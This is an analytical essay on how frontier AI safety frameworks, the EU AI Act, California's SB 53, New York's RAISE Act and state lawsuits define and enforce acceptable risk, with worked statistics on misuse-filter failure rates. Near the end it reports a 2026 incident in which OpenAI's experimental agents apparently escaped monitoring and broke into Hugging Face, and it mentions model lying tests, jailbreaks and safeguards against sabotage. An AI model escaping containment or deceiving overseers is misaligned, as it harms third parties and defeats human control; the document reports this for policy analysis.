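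In April 2025 OpenAI kept two capability levels, high and critical, but changed the requirements for each. A model with high capability now needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release, and one with critical capability also needs them during development. An internal group of safety advisers reviews the safeguards, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. The 2023 text relied on a model's score, whereas the 2025 text relies on a judgment about whether safeguards are sufficient and gives no figure for that.

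The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which makes its conditions stricter in one respect than Anthropic's. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework, and in September it described safety cases as an "aspirational north star". Anthropic has used the same metaphor, and in both cases the company can fall short of the goal for years without being in breach.

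Google DeepMind's policy was already closer to judged risk. Its Frontier Safety Framework relies on *critical capability levels*, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Under the September 2025 version, staff write a safety case for a model that reaches one, and the model can go on general release only after an internal governance body finds the safety case adequate. The framework aims to reduce risks to "manageable" levels, again a risk threshold without a number. A year before Anthropic's rewrite, Google DeepMind was already presenting its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warning that whether it adopted them might depend on what others did.

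### xAI's numerical limits

By contrast, Elon Musk's company xAI set numerical conditions for release in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. A model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted queries", which are requests for dangerous help, such as help with biological weapons. It must also lie less than half the time on MASK, a public test that establishes a model's beliefs and then pressures it to contradict them.

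These limits are easy to check, and it is clear when a model fails them, which is hard to say of a requirement to "sufficiently minimize" risk. But they are a rather indirect measure of catastrophic risk. The answer rate shows how often a model complies with a fixed list of requests, not whether its answers would help anyone build a weapon or what happens when an attacker rewords the question. If each attempt has an independent 1 in 20 chance of success, an attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts.

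The limit also has no confidence level. A model that answers 8 of 200 restricted queries passes with a measured rate of 4%, but the 95% upper bound is about 7%, so its true rate could easily be over the limit.

MASK is an even less direct measure of the danger xAI uses it to address, which is losing control of a model. Lying is relevant to that danger, but a model that never lies under pressure could still do damage through a mistaken goal, and a model that lies 49% of the time would pass. xAI's limits are therefore precise in a way that other companies' policies are not, but they have no demonstrated connection to the harm.

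### Why a risk threshold is better in principle

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) examined whether companies should set limits on risk directly. A risk threshold might state that the chance of criminals using a model to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. Like the Frontier Model Forum, they consider risk thresholds closer than capability thresholds to what people care about, but think risk is too hard to estimate reliably for now.

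Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that a company decide how much risk is acceptable, use that figure to help choose its capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. Risk estimates should inform this decision but not determine it, though they could play a more direct part if they become more reliable. Koessler and colleagues think regulators, not companies, should ultimately set the risk thresholds.

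An invented example shows the method and its weakness. Suppose 50 groups a year try to make a biological weapon and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, making the yearly risk about 0.5%. A company decides its model may add at most 0.1 percentage points. The model can therefore raise each group's chance from 1 to at most 1.2 in 10,000, an increase of a fifth. Testers can compare volunteers with and without the model, and the model crosses the capability threshold if it helps by more than a fifth.

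If there are 500 such groups, the same limit on risk permits an increase of only one-fiftieth, which no affordable trial could detect. The capability threshold is then ten times too loose because the company guessed the number of terrorist groups wrong. Still, the company had to write its guess down, so an intelligence agency could correct it, whereas a threshold chosen by instinct relies on the same guess without stating it.

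Anthropic's version 3 follows only part of this advice. The company's reports focus on overall risk, but it hasn't said how much risk would be too much. It has also loosened the link between its capability thresholds and its decisions, whereas Koessler and colleagues wanted companies to keep relying on that link until their risk estimates improved.

### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, December 2025) compared twelve companies' frameworks against ordinary risk management practice. Its 65 criteria, drawn from industries where failures can kill, covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%.

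They also calculated that a company that matched the best existing practice among the twelve on every criterion would score 52%. Most companies could therefore improve a lot by copying others, but would still fall well short of a full score. Almost every framework failed to set a quantitative limit on acceptable risk or to specify the capabilities at which development would pause.

The scores rate the written frameworks, so a company with excellent engineers but a vague framework would score poorly. They also predate version 3 of Anthropic's framework, which would probably score higher on risk analysis, because of its regular risk reports, and lower on the conditions for a pause.

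## What AI laws and codes require: from "ensure" to acceptable risk

Like most company frameworks, the main AI laws put no number on acceptable risk. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers many kinds of AI, and a Code of Practice sets out how developers of the most capable models can comply with it. California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier models. The table sorts the duties in these laws and the code by the five forms of promise a company could make about its misuse filter. It includes some American wording that never became law or didn't last.

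| Form | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of result | "Ensure" that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements | None |
| Qualified duty | Reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" | Take "reasonable care" to prevent unreasonable risks (California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024) |
| Risk threshold | Residual risk "judged to be acceptable" | No deployment that creates an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" (New York's 2025 text, since replaced) |
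| Threshold with a confidence level | None | "Reasonable assurance" that there is no unreasonable risk (a mid-2024 draft of SB 1047) |
| Procedural duty | Justify each release in a written report (Code of Practice) | Publish a safety framework and comply with it (California, New York, Illinois) |

### What providers of high-risk systems must "ensure"

The AI Act's most detailed requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or AI used as a safety component in a machine. *Article 16*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to "ensure" that the system meets them and to demonstrate this if a national authority makes a reasoned request.

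This looks like a duty of result, since nothing in the sentence limits it to reasonable effort. But the result is compliance with a list of requirements, most of which allow for some harm. A provider isn't automatically in breach because its hiring tool wrongly rejects one qualified applicant.

The central requirement is a risk management system that runs for the whole life of the product. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". The overall test matters because small risks add up. If a system has 20 independent hazards, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing serious harm in a year, the chance that at least one does is about 2%.

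Article 9 doesn't specify who judges whether the risk is acceptable. In practice the provider judges first, and an authority may disagree later. The European Parliament had wanted the risk to be "reasonably judged" acceptable, but the final text omits "reasonably". That word could have helped an authority overrule a complacent provider, or helped a provider argue that a further precaution cost too much.

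The duty to eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" also doesn't mention cost. Suppose a second model could recheck every rejection by the hiring tool, but this would double the running costs and save only one applicant in a million from a wrongful rejection. The recheck is technically feasible, so on a literal reading the provider has to add it. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* interprets the duty more leniently, linking acceptable residual risk to proportionality and to "as low as reasonably practicable", a British principle that takes cost into account.

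Article 9 gives that interpretation some support because it covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate and calls for an "appropriate balance" between measures. But the Commission objected when medical device makers relied on the same idea, and Article 9 lacks the benefit-risk limit that lawmakers later added for those makers. A cautious provider would therefore probably add the second model or record why it isn't feasible.

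Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably mitigate. Read literally, this restriction excludes a serious danger that no redesign or warning could reduce. Such a danger would not be subject to the acceptability test, although it may be the best reason not to sell the system. A court would have good grounds to avoid this reading, since one aim of the Act is a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights.

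Article 9 comes closest to a confidence requirement in its testing rules. Providers must test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined beforehand. Suppose the hiring tool's provider allows at most 2% of qualified applicants to be wrongly rejected, and finds 8 wrong rejections among 500 qualified applicants. The measured rate of 1.6% is within the limit, but the 95% upper confidence bound, about 2.9%, exceeds it. Article 9 doesn't specify which figure must meet the threshold, so two providers with identical data could reach opposite conclusions.

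The European Commission's *Article 15* adds a duty to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to declare that level in the instructions for use. This helps because customers can check a stated figure more easily than they can argue about what is appropriate. Article 15 doesn't require a confidence interval, whereas the FDA requires one on the label of AI retinal scanners.

The same article requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, but "resilient", without qualification, to outsiders who exploit their vulnerabilities. The wording is therefore stricter for attacks than for accidents, although attacks are harder to stop. The next sentence softens this by asking for cybersecurity measures "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies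 legal shortcomings in these provisions and in the equivalent ones for general-purpose models.

### Later deadlines and an unfinished standard

These duties don't apply yet. They were generally due to start on 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments postponed them that July. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and biometrics, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the delay.

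As with medical devices, a provider that follows a harmonised standard can presume that it complies with the law. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from the European standards bodies CEN-CENELEC, announced the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, on quality management. The standard became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers how a company organises its work, so it helps mainly with the procedural duties.

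The risk management standard, which could help a provider decide what is "acceptable", is still a draft. iTeh, a shop that sells standards, lists its publication date as 30 March 2027 (*AI Risk Management*). DIN (2026), the German standards body, took comments on the draft until 11 November. If this consultation goes well, the standards bodies may skip the final vote on AI standards, in which case they will address the comments only in the next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025).

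The standard probably won't set a numerical level of acceptable risk. The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify a level itself. It defines acceptable risk as the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society", so each provider has to work out what those values are. For physical injuries, a provider could at least start from the accident rates of existing products.

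Acceptable risk is harder to set for fundamental rights. The draft counts interference with them as a harm even if the person never notices it, and it recognises some rights as absolute, meaning nobody may infringe them in any circumstances. The only obviously acceptable rate for infringing an absolute right is zero, which no amount of testing can demonstrate. One annex deals with criteria for rights, but a provider that sets a limit of "at most 1 in 10,000" for infringing an absolute right will have trouble defending it.

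### Two changes of wording in 2026

The July amendments also softened one use of "ensure". The Act had required companies that provide or use AI to ensure that their staff understood it well enough. Lawmakers decided this was too strict for many companies, especially small ones, so the Act now requires only that companies take measures to support staff in learning about AI. The change is smaller than it sounds, because the old duty already had the qualifier "to their best extent".

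The amendments also ban marketing AI systems intended to generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of people who haven't consented. The ban is very relevant to misuse filters because it also covers systems with other purposes if such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent it.

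One bad image is therefore not enough to prove a breach. A prompt that works once in 100,000 attempts is probably not "reproducible", whereas a jailbreak that works nearly every time clearly is. Under the preamble to the amendments, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images, taking into account foreseeable attempts to get around them. "Sufficiently" sets a risk threshold without a number. "Demonstrably" adds a requirement for evidence, which many qualified duties lack, and a provider with an effective but untested filter would struggle to meet it.

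### How the Code of Practice decides that a risk is acceptable

Separate rules apply to general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, which roughly means that the most advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. *Article 55*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, requires the developer to "assess and mitigate" these risks and ensure "an adequate level" of cybersecurity. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

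It is unclear how far a duty to "mitigate" requires a developer to reduce a risk. A developer that cuts a large risk by a tenth has mitigated it, and so has one that nearly eliminates it. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets a stopping point by requiring the developer to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Signing the Code is voluntary. A company can rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. A company that follows neither the Code nor such a standard must show the Commission that it has "alternative adequate means" of compliance.

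The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* divides this decision into steps. The developer first estimates the probability and severity of each systemic risk, using either numbers or words such as "moderate". It then compares the model with *risk tiers* defined in advance. These tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, though they may also include risk estimates, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. In the terms used for company policies, most tiers will be capability thresholds. Meta's 2025 framework already worked in a similar way, with separate levels at which the company would release a model, withhold it or stop development.

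The developer must also leave a *safety margin* that allows for testers failing to get the model's best performance, improvements after the assessment, people circumventing safeguards, and how accurate similar assessments have been in the past.

Suppose a company places a model in its unacceptable tier once the model can complete 40% of a weapons-planning exercise, and its current model completes 30%. Skilled outsiders have achieved scores about a quarter higher with the company's models than its own testers did, and later updates have raised scores by another tenth. Allowing for both gives 30% × 1.25 × 1.1, or about 41%, so the company should treat the tier as reached.

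Such a margin serves much the same purpose as a confidence bound, and it can also cover problems that a bound leaves out, such as testers' lack of skill. But it has no stated error rate. The Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate", so a company that wants to release its model can argue for a small one.

If the developer determines that the risks are acceptable, it may proceed. Otherwise, or if the risks will foreseeably soon become unacceptable, it must first take measures to make them acceptable, which can include withholding or recalling the model, and then repeat the assessment. Unlike Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies, this rule makes no exception for cases where competitors are careless. A company might try to account for competitors in its own acceptance criteria, but it would then have to explain why a risk becomes acceptable because another company is taking it.

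The company must include that explanation in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, before it puts the model on the market. The report must contain a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, the size of the safety margins, and the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It must also include the test results and at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Requiring the conditions is a particularly good idea because everyone then knows what to check, such as whether the misuse filters are switched on if the company's argument depends on them.

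The developer is therefore still the first to judge its own model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers set their own level of acceptable risk under the Code but must fix it in advance. They must also justify it, which few had done in public. The Future of Life Institute compared companies' 2025 policies with the Code and found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had explained how it defined its thresholds. It could find no framework from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai.

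Independent evaluators get a limited role. After release, developers must normally give enough of them free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators who follow the rules can publish their findings, and the developer normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. This limit is much better than the veto Anthropic had over METR's reviews, although those reviews also drew on confidential company information.

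The AI Office needs competent staff to judge whether a justification is adequate. The experts who led drafting of this part of the Code endorsed a proposal to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. They had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, and warned that the threshold of 10²⁵ calculations might soon cover hundreds of models.

The Code lists "techniques that provide high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" as an example of a safeguard, so developers do not have to use them. The techniques are close to what Dalrymple and colleagues proposed.

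### California's three standards in one year

California's legislature tried three standards for one bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it that February to regulate models trained with very large amounts of computing power. In the early drafts, a developer could avoid most of the bill's duties if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had, or might come close to having, a hazardous capability, such as helping someone make a mass-casualty weapon.

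This test was demanding because developers had to exclude a possibility, rather than show that its probability was low. About 30,000 trials without a failure support the claim that a misuse filter fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, but they don't exclude the possibility that it fails once in 20,000. The word "reasonably" gave developers some room, but how much was unclear. A developer that couldn't meet the test could still go ahead if it took the precautions in the rest of the bill.

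By the summer, the bill instead required a safety protocol that would provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer's models posed no unreasonable risk of critical harm. A definition said that this didn't mean full or practical certainty. Of all the texts in the table, this draft comes closest to a threshold with a confidence level. "Unreasonable risk" sets the limit, and "reasonable assurance" describes how sure the developer must be of staying within it. Device regulators also use the phrase "reasonable assurance", but they have decades of rules about what evidence supports it, while AI developers had no comparable rules.

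In August, after AI companies objected, legislators replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". The final bill required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models from posing unreasonable risks of critical harm. Wiener argued that companies would know better what to expect under this standard because courts have applied it in negligence cases for centuries.

The new wording moved attention from what the developer knew about its model to how the developer behaved. A company that is only 70% sure its safeguards would stop a serious attacker can hardly claim reasonable assurance. But it may have taken reasonable care if no careful competitor had better safeguards or tests, which is quite likely in a young industry. Courts occasionally find a whole industry careless, so following common practice isn't a complete defence.

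Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main objection was that it covered models based on size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings, and could give the public "a false sense of security". That objection would have applied under any of the three standards.

### SB 53: follow your own framework

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which drops the requirement for a particular level of safety. A large developer must publish and follow a framework describing its approach to matters such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of its models. The law defines *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. But it doesn't set a maximum probability for such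 an incident, so a company whose framework accepted a 5% chance of catastrophe could comply with this part of the law by following that framework.

The company can also change its framework, but it has to publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. It could therefore loosen a safeguard and release a model before the public learns of the change.

SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers must not make such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that calls a risk "very low" on good evidence is therefore not in breach if it turns out to be wrong, but one that sincerely believes the risk is very low without a sensible basis could be.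 This is the closest SB 53 comes to a rule about confidence, and it applies only to developers that make such a statement.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends SB 53's general approach. It argues that AI changes so quickly that strict rules may soon be wrong, but that waiting for better evidence could leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence by having companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safeguards and disclose their reasons for them, while the government checks their claims. This is a good argument for disclosure, but a weaker one for letting each company decide how much danger to the public is acceptable, since technical expertise doesn't settle that question. Singer and colleagues don't think SB 53 is enough in the long run, and want California to build its capacity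 to evaluate models and to get enough information about serious incidents.

### The rule New York gave up

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, was much firmer. It barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". It defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. A company that honestly misjudged a dangerous model could still have broken the law, because its own assessment didn't determine whether the risk was unreasonable.

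The legislature defined the harm precisely but left "unreasonable" open. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of killing 100 people would cause an average of 0.1 deaths a year, probably fewer than many popular car models cause. Some judges would find that reasonable for a useful product, while others would think no company should take a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 100 people, however low the average. A developer would have had to guess which view a court would take, and the rule listed no tests that would make it legally safe to proceed.

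Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended act applies from 1 January 2027. It replaces the ban with duties modelled on California's, requiring large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

A developer that releases a dangerous model while following a weak framework would have violated the first version of the act but complies with the amended one. Skipping a promised test of a harmless model violates only the amended version. The amended version is easier to apply and spares companies from having to satisfy two quite different state laws, but New York's act no longer prohibits releasing a model that is too dangerous.

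Illinois followed in 2026 with a law that Singer and colleagues describe as inspired by SB 53, so it too relies on companies' own frameworks. The federal government's framework is voluntary and doesn't by itself require developers to reach any level of assurance.

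## Enforcement: what a regulator can show has been broken

The main AI laws don't set a numerical limit on acceptable risk, so a regulator can rarely prove a breach just by showing that a model was too dangerous. It has to prove something more specific, such as a harmful outcome, a lack of care, a missing test or a false statement. The wording of the company's promise determines which of these is enough.

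### One leak from the misuse filter

Suppose a user gets past the misuse filter, obtains instructions for making a pathogen and posts the transcript online. Nobody is hurt, but a regulator opens a case against the company.

| Form of the promise | What the regulator must prove | Where the case can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of result | A user got help. | The answer added nothing to a textbook, or the court reads "ensure" as a duty of effort. |
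| Qualified duty | The company took less care than a reasonable developer would. | Other developers' filters were no better, or nobody could have foreseen the jailbreak. |
| Risk threshold | The true failure rate was above 1 in 10,000. | One leak is compatible with the promised rate. |
| Threshold with a confidence level | The company had no adequate test results on release day. | The promise doesn't define an adequate test. |
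| Procedural duty | Staff skipped a step in the company's policy. | The policy requires only "appropriate" steps. |

The transcript comes close to proving a breach only under the duty of result. Under the qualified duty, it gives the regulator a reason to look for better evidence, such as an email in which a manager refuses to pay for a second filter the engineers wanted.

The regulator needs several leaks to prove that the company exceeded a risk threshold. Suppose the company has logged 20,000 forbidden requests since release. A filter that exactly meets the promised rate of one leak in 10,000 would let two of them through on average, and five or more just over 5% of the time. The regulator would therefore need to find at least six leaks to rule out bad luck with 95% confidence, and the company may not have noticed all of them.

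The regulator could also run its own test. With 30,000 forbidden requests, there are three possible results:

| Leaks in 30,000 requests | What the test shows with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | The failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. |
| 1 to 6 | Nothing either way |
| 7 or more | The failure rate is above 1 in 10,000. |

A filter that leaks five times as often as promised would almost certainly produce at least seven leaks, enough for the regulator to prove a breach. One that leaks twice as often as promised would produce six or fewer about 60% of the time, and in those cases the regulator could not prove a breach.

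Adding a confidence level to the promise changes who benefits from an inconclusive result. If the company's own test before release produced three leaks, a regulator can't use that result to prove that the filter leaks more often than promised. But if the company promised to *demonstrate* the rate at a stated confidence level before release, the same result puts it in breach, because three leaks are too many to support the claim at that level. The regulator can establish the breach from the test file, without waiting for anyone to misuse the model. If the promise doesn't specify what kind of requests to use, though, the company could pass with 30,000 crude questions that no real attacker would ask.

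Whatever form the promise took, the regulator may also be able to prove that the company said something false. If the company told customers that its filter blocks all dangerous requests, a transcript of one getting through proves the statement false. A company that only called its filter "robust" can reply that robust filters still fail occasionally. American courts also tend to disregard vague boasts, which they call *puffery*, because they don't expect sensible customers to rely on them.

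### Why precise promises carry more risk

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to write vague ones. Suppose company A promises to send its filter 30,000 test requests before each release, but its staff stop at 28,000 because a deadline is close. Company B promises "appropriate testing" and sends 500. Company A has broken the law and company B probably hasn't, although A knows far more about its filter. A's lawyers will probably advise it to use vaguer wording, as B did.

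Honest reporting also becomes riskier. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and suffered only some embarrassment. A company that made the same admission about its framework under SB 53 could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A court would presumably set a much lower penalty for a three-day delay, but a cautious company might prefer not to promise a date.

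Companies can only be so vague, because the law lists topics that a framework must address and customers may want more detail. But nobody has yet settled how precise a framework must be. Singer and colleagues list the level of detail among the choices California faces in implementing the law. A common minimum would remove much of the incentive to be vague, since being precise would no longer expose a company to more legal risk than its rivals.

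Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked for a stricter California law in August 2026, after lobbying against SB 53 the year before. One expert told the magazine that a stricter law might also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors.

### The Midas Project's allegation

The first public dispute about whether a company had followed its framework came about a month after SB 53 took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and rated it "high" for cybersecurity risk, its first model to get that rating. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required special safeguards for such a model, to stop it from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

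OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It said the safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that this model lacked that ability. The company conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report released with the model.

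One of the two disputes is about what the text means. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that it didn't look ambiguous to him. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, but they tend to interpret ambiguous laws that impose punishments in the defendant's favour. It is unclear which approach they would take to a company's own framework under SB 53, but the second would protect a company that drafted its framework sloppily.

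The other dispute is about whether the model was capable of long-range autonomy. OpenAI relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgement, and admitted that it has no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI therefore couldn't prove the model lacked it, especially since an earlier, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. This is a fair criticism of the evidence, but it proves a breach only if the framework required OpenAI to show that the ability was missing. OpenAI did judge that it was missing, which would be enough if the framework required only a judgement.

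The Midas Project could allege a violation because OpenAI's framework named specific safeguards and a specific trigger. If OpenAI had promised only "appropriate" safeguards, the group would have had little to allege. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the possible violation embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little, "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice". The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

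### Separate documents for the law and for everything else

The Midas Project had relied on the Preparedness Framework, but in May 2026 OpenAI issued a separate, overlapping document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and named it as its framework under the California law. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the "foundation" of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. Nothing in the announcement connects the new document with the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

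The new framework promises that OpenAI will reduce systemic risks to "acceptable levels" and will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is higher. It doesn't define an acceptable level. It sorts models into three tiers of capability for each of several dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and staff use "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" to decide whether a model has reached a tier.

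Before deployment, OpenAI also compares test scores with levels it has set in advance. Reaching a level doesn't by itself put a model in a higher tier, so the levels don't give a regulator something firm to enforce. According to the framework, some tests can help rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, but passing them doesn't establish that it has. OpenAI adds that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule this out. This is a sensible precaution, but OpenAI describes it as past practice and doesn't commit to always following it.

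A regulator would therefore struggle to prove that OpenAI had released a model with unacceptable risk unless the company's own staff had reached that conclusion and released it anyway. The procedural promises are easier to enforce. OpenAI commits to running the tests and documenting why the risk is acceptable, including foreseeable conditions in which that justification may no longer hold. After one leak from a misuse filter, a regulator could ask for this document and check whether it exists, when staff wrote it and whether they ignored one of its conditions.

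Anthropic similarly calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a "voluntary framework" and deals with its statutory duties in separate compliance frameworks. It explains that the policy uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence, whereas SB 53 also covers much smaller disasters. Anthropic also wants to keep the policy focused on its most important measures.

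This defence is reasonable, because a single document would have to use several definitions of the same term and change whenever a legislature amended one of them. Keeping the documents separate may also protect ambitious goals. If every goal in a voluntary policy were enforceable, a careful lawyer would remove the ones the company might miss, and the public would learn less about what the company is trying to do.

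The danger is that a company gets public credit for the ambitious document while a regulator can enforce only the cautious one. Outsiders have to compare the two to find out which promises are enforceable. Calling a policy voluntary doesn't fully exempt it from enforcement, because a company that publishes a safety policy and ignores it may well be breaking SB 53's ban on misleading statements. Separating the documents therefore protects a company most when it misses a goal it presented as uncertain, and least when it claims to be doing something that it isn't.

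### Eight states sue over claims of safety

State attorneys general have mostly used rules against misleading statements that long predate the AI laws. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Their main allegation is that OpenAI claimed its products were safe without good grounds when they were harmful, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states' examples include dangerous medical advice and conversations that encouraged suicide or violence, with particular emphasis on children. Iowa has a separate count about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs had already sued in June for deceptive trade practices and public nuisance.

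The legal basis is mostly general consumer law. Nebraska, for example, relies on its Consumer Protection Act, its Uniform Deceptive Trade Practices Act and a newer law on online design for children, according to KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026). None of these laws requires a state to prove that the company departed from a safety framework.

A state must still prove that a particular statement misled people, which will be harder for some statements than others. The states object to OpenAI's description of its product as generally "trustworthy and reliable", which a court might dismiss as puffery. Claims about protections for children are more specific and so easier to compare with what the product did. OpenAI has replied that it has "industry-leading" protections for young users, while "no system can be perfect", according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging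 ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). With so many users, some harmful answers are almost inevitable, so the states would have to show that the company led people to expect fewer than it had reason to expect. If OpenAI had published a failure rate, the states could check it against the company's logs.

Admitting to some risk doesn't keep a company out of court either. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, at the press conference announcing the suits. She quoted him as saying that the world should accept "some bad things happening" for the benefits of AI, and answered that attorneys general "refuse to accept that".

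Four non-profit groups have sued five AI developers in California on the basis of what the developers' leaders say about the danger. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who estimated a roughly 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly". An honest estimate is not itself a violation, and it can help a company defend itself against the charge of having hidden the risk, though a company might still conclude that it is safer not to mention any probability.

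The states suing OpenAI want court orders as well as money. Arkansas wants $10,000 per violation and a pause in testing advanced models (Stan, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*, 2026). Some of the suits seek limits on developing self-improving AI unless someone can demonstrate that it is aligned with human values (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois have no such requirement, so if the suing states win, they may get more from consumer law than those three legislatures were willing to enact.

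### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, mainly over a July attack in which hundreds of the company's experimental agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names two legal grounds on its first page, which doesn't mention SB 53. One ground is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public authorities stop a public nuisance.

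The state accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it tested models under close monitoring in secure environments, while failing to follow "its own internal policies". The state also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. According to the summary of the counts in *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), the state cites the misleading assurances as one example of a fraudulent practice, and the development of highly capable models without safeguards that match the risk as an unfair practice. The nuisance claim covers both the break-ins and the continuing danger to anyone in California with an internet-connected computer.

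The state's claims require different kinds of proof. The fraud claim requires a misleading statement. The unfairness claim resembles a qualified duty because it depends on how the company's precautions compare with the danger. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on any promise, so OpenAI can't defeat it by showing that it followed its framework.

SB 53 may have been a poor fit for these events. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers models the company has deployed externally and, "in some cases", models used internally. OpenAI could argue that it didn't breach the framework because the framework doesn't cover experimental models under test. If that is right, the framework didn't cover some of the most dangerous work the company was doing.

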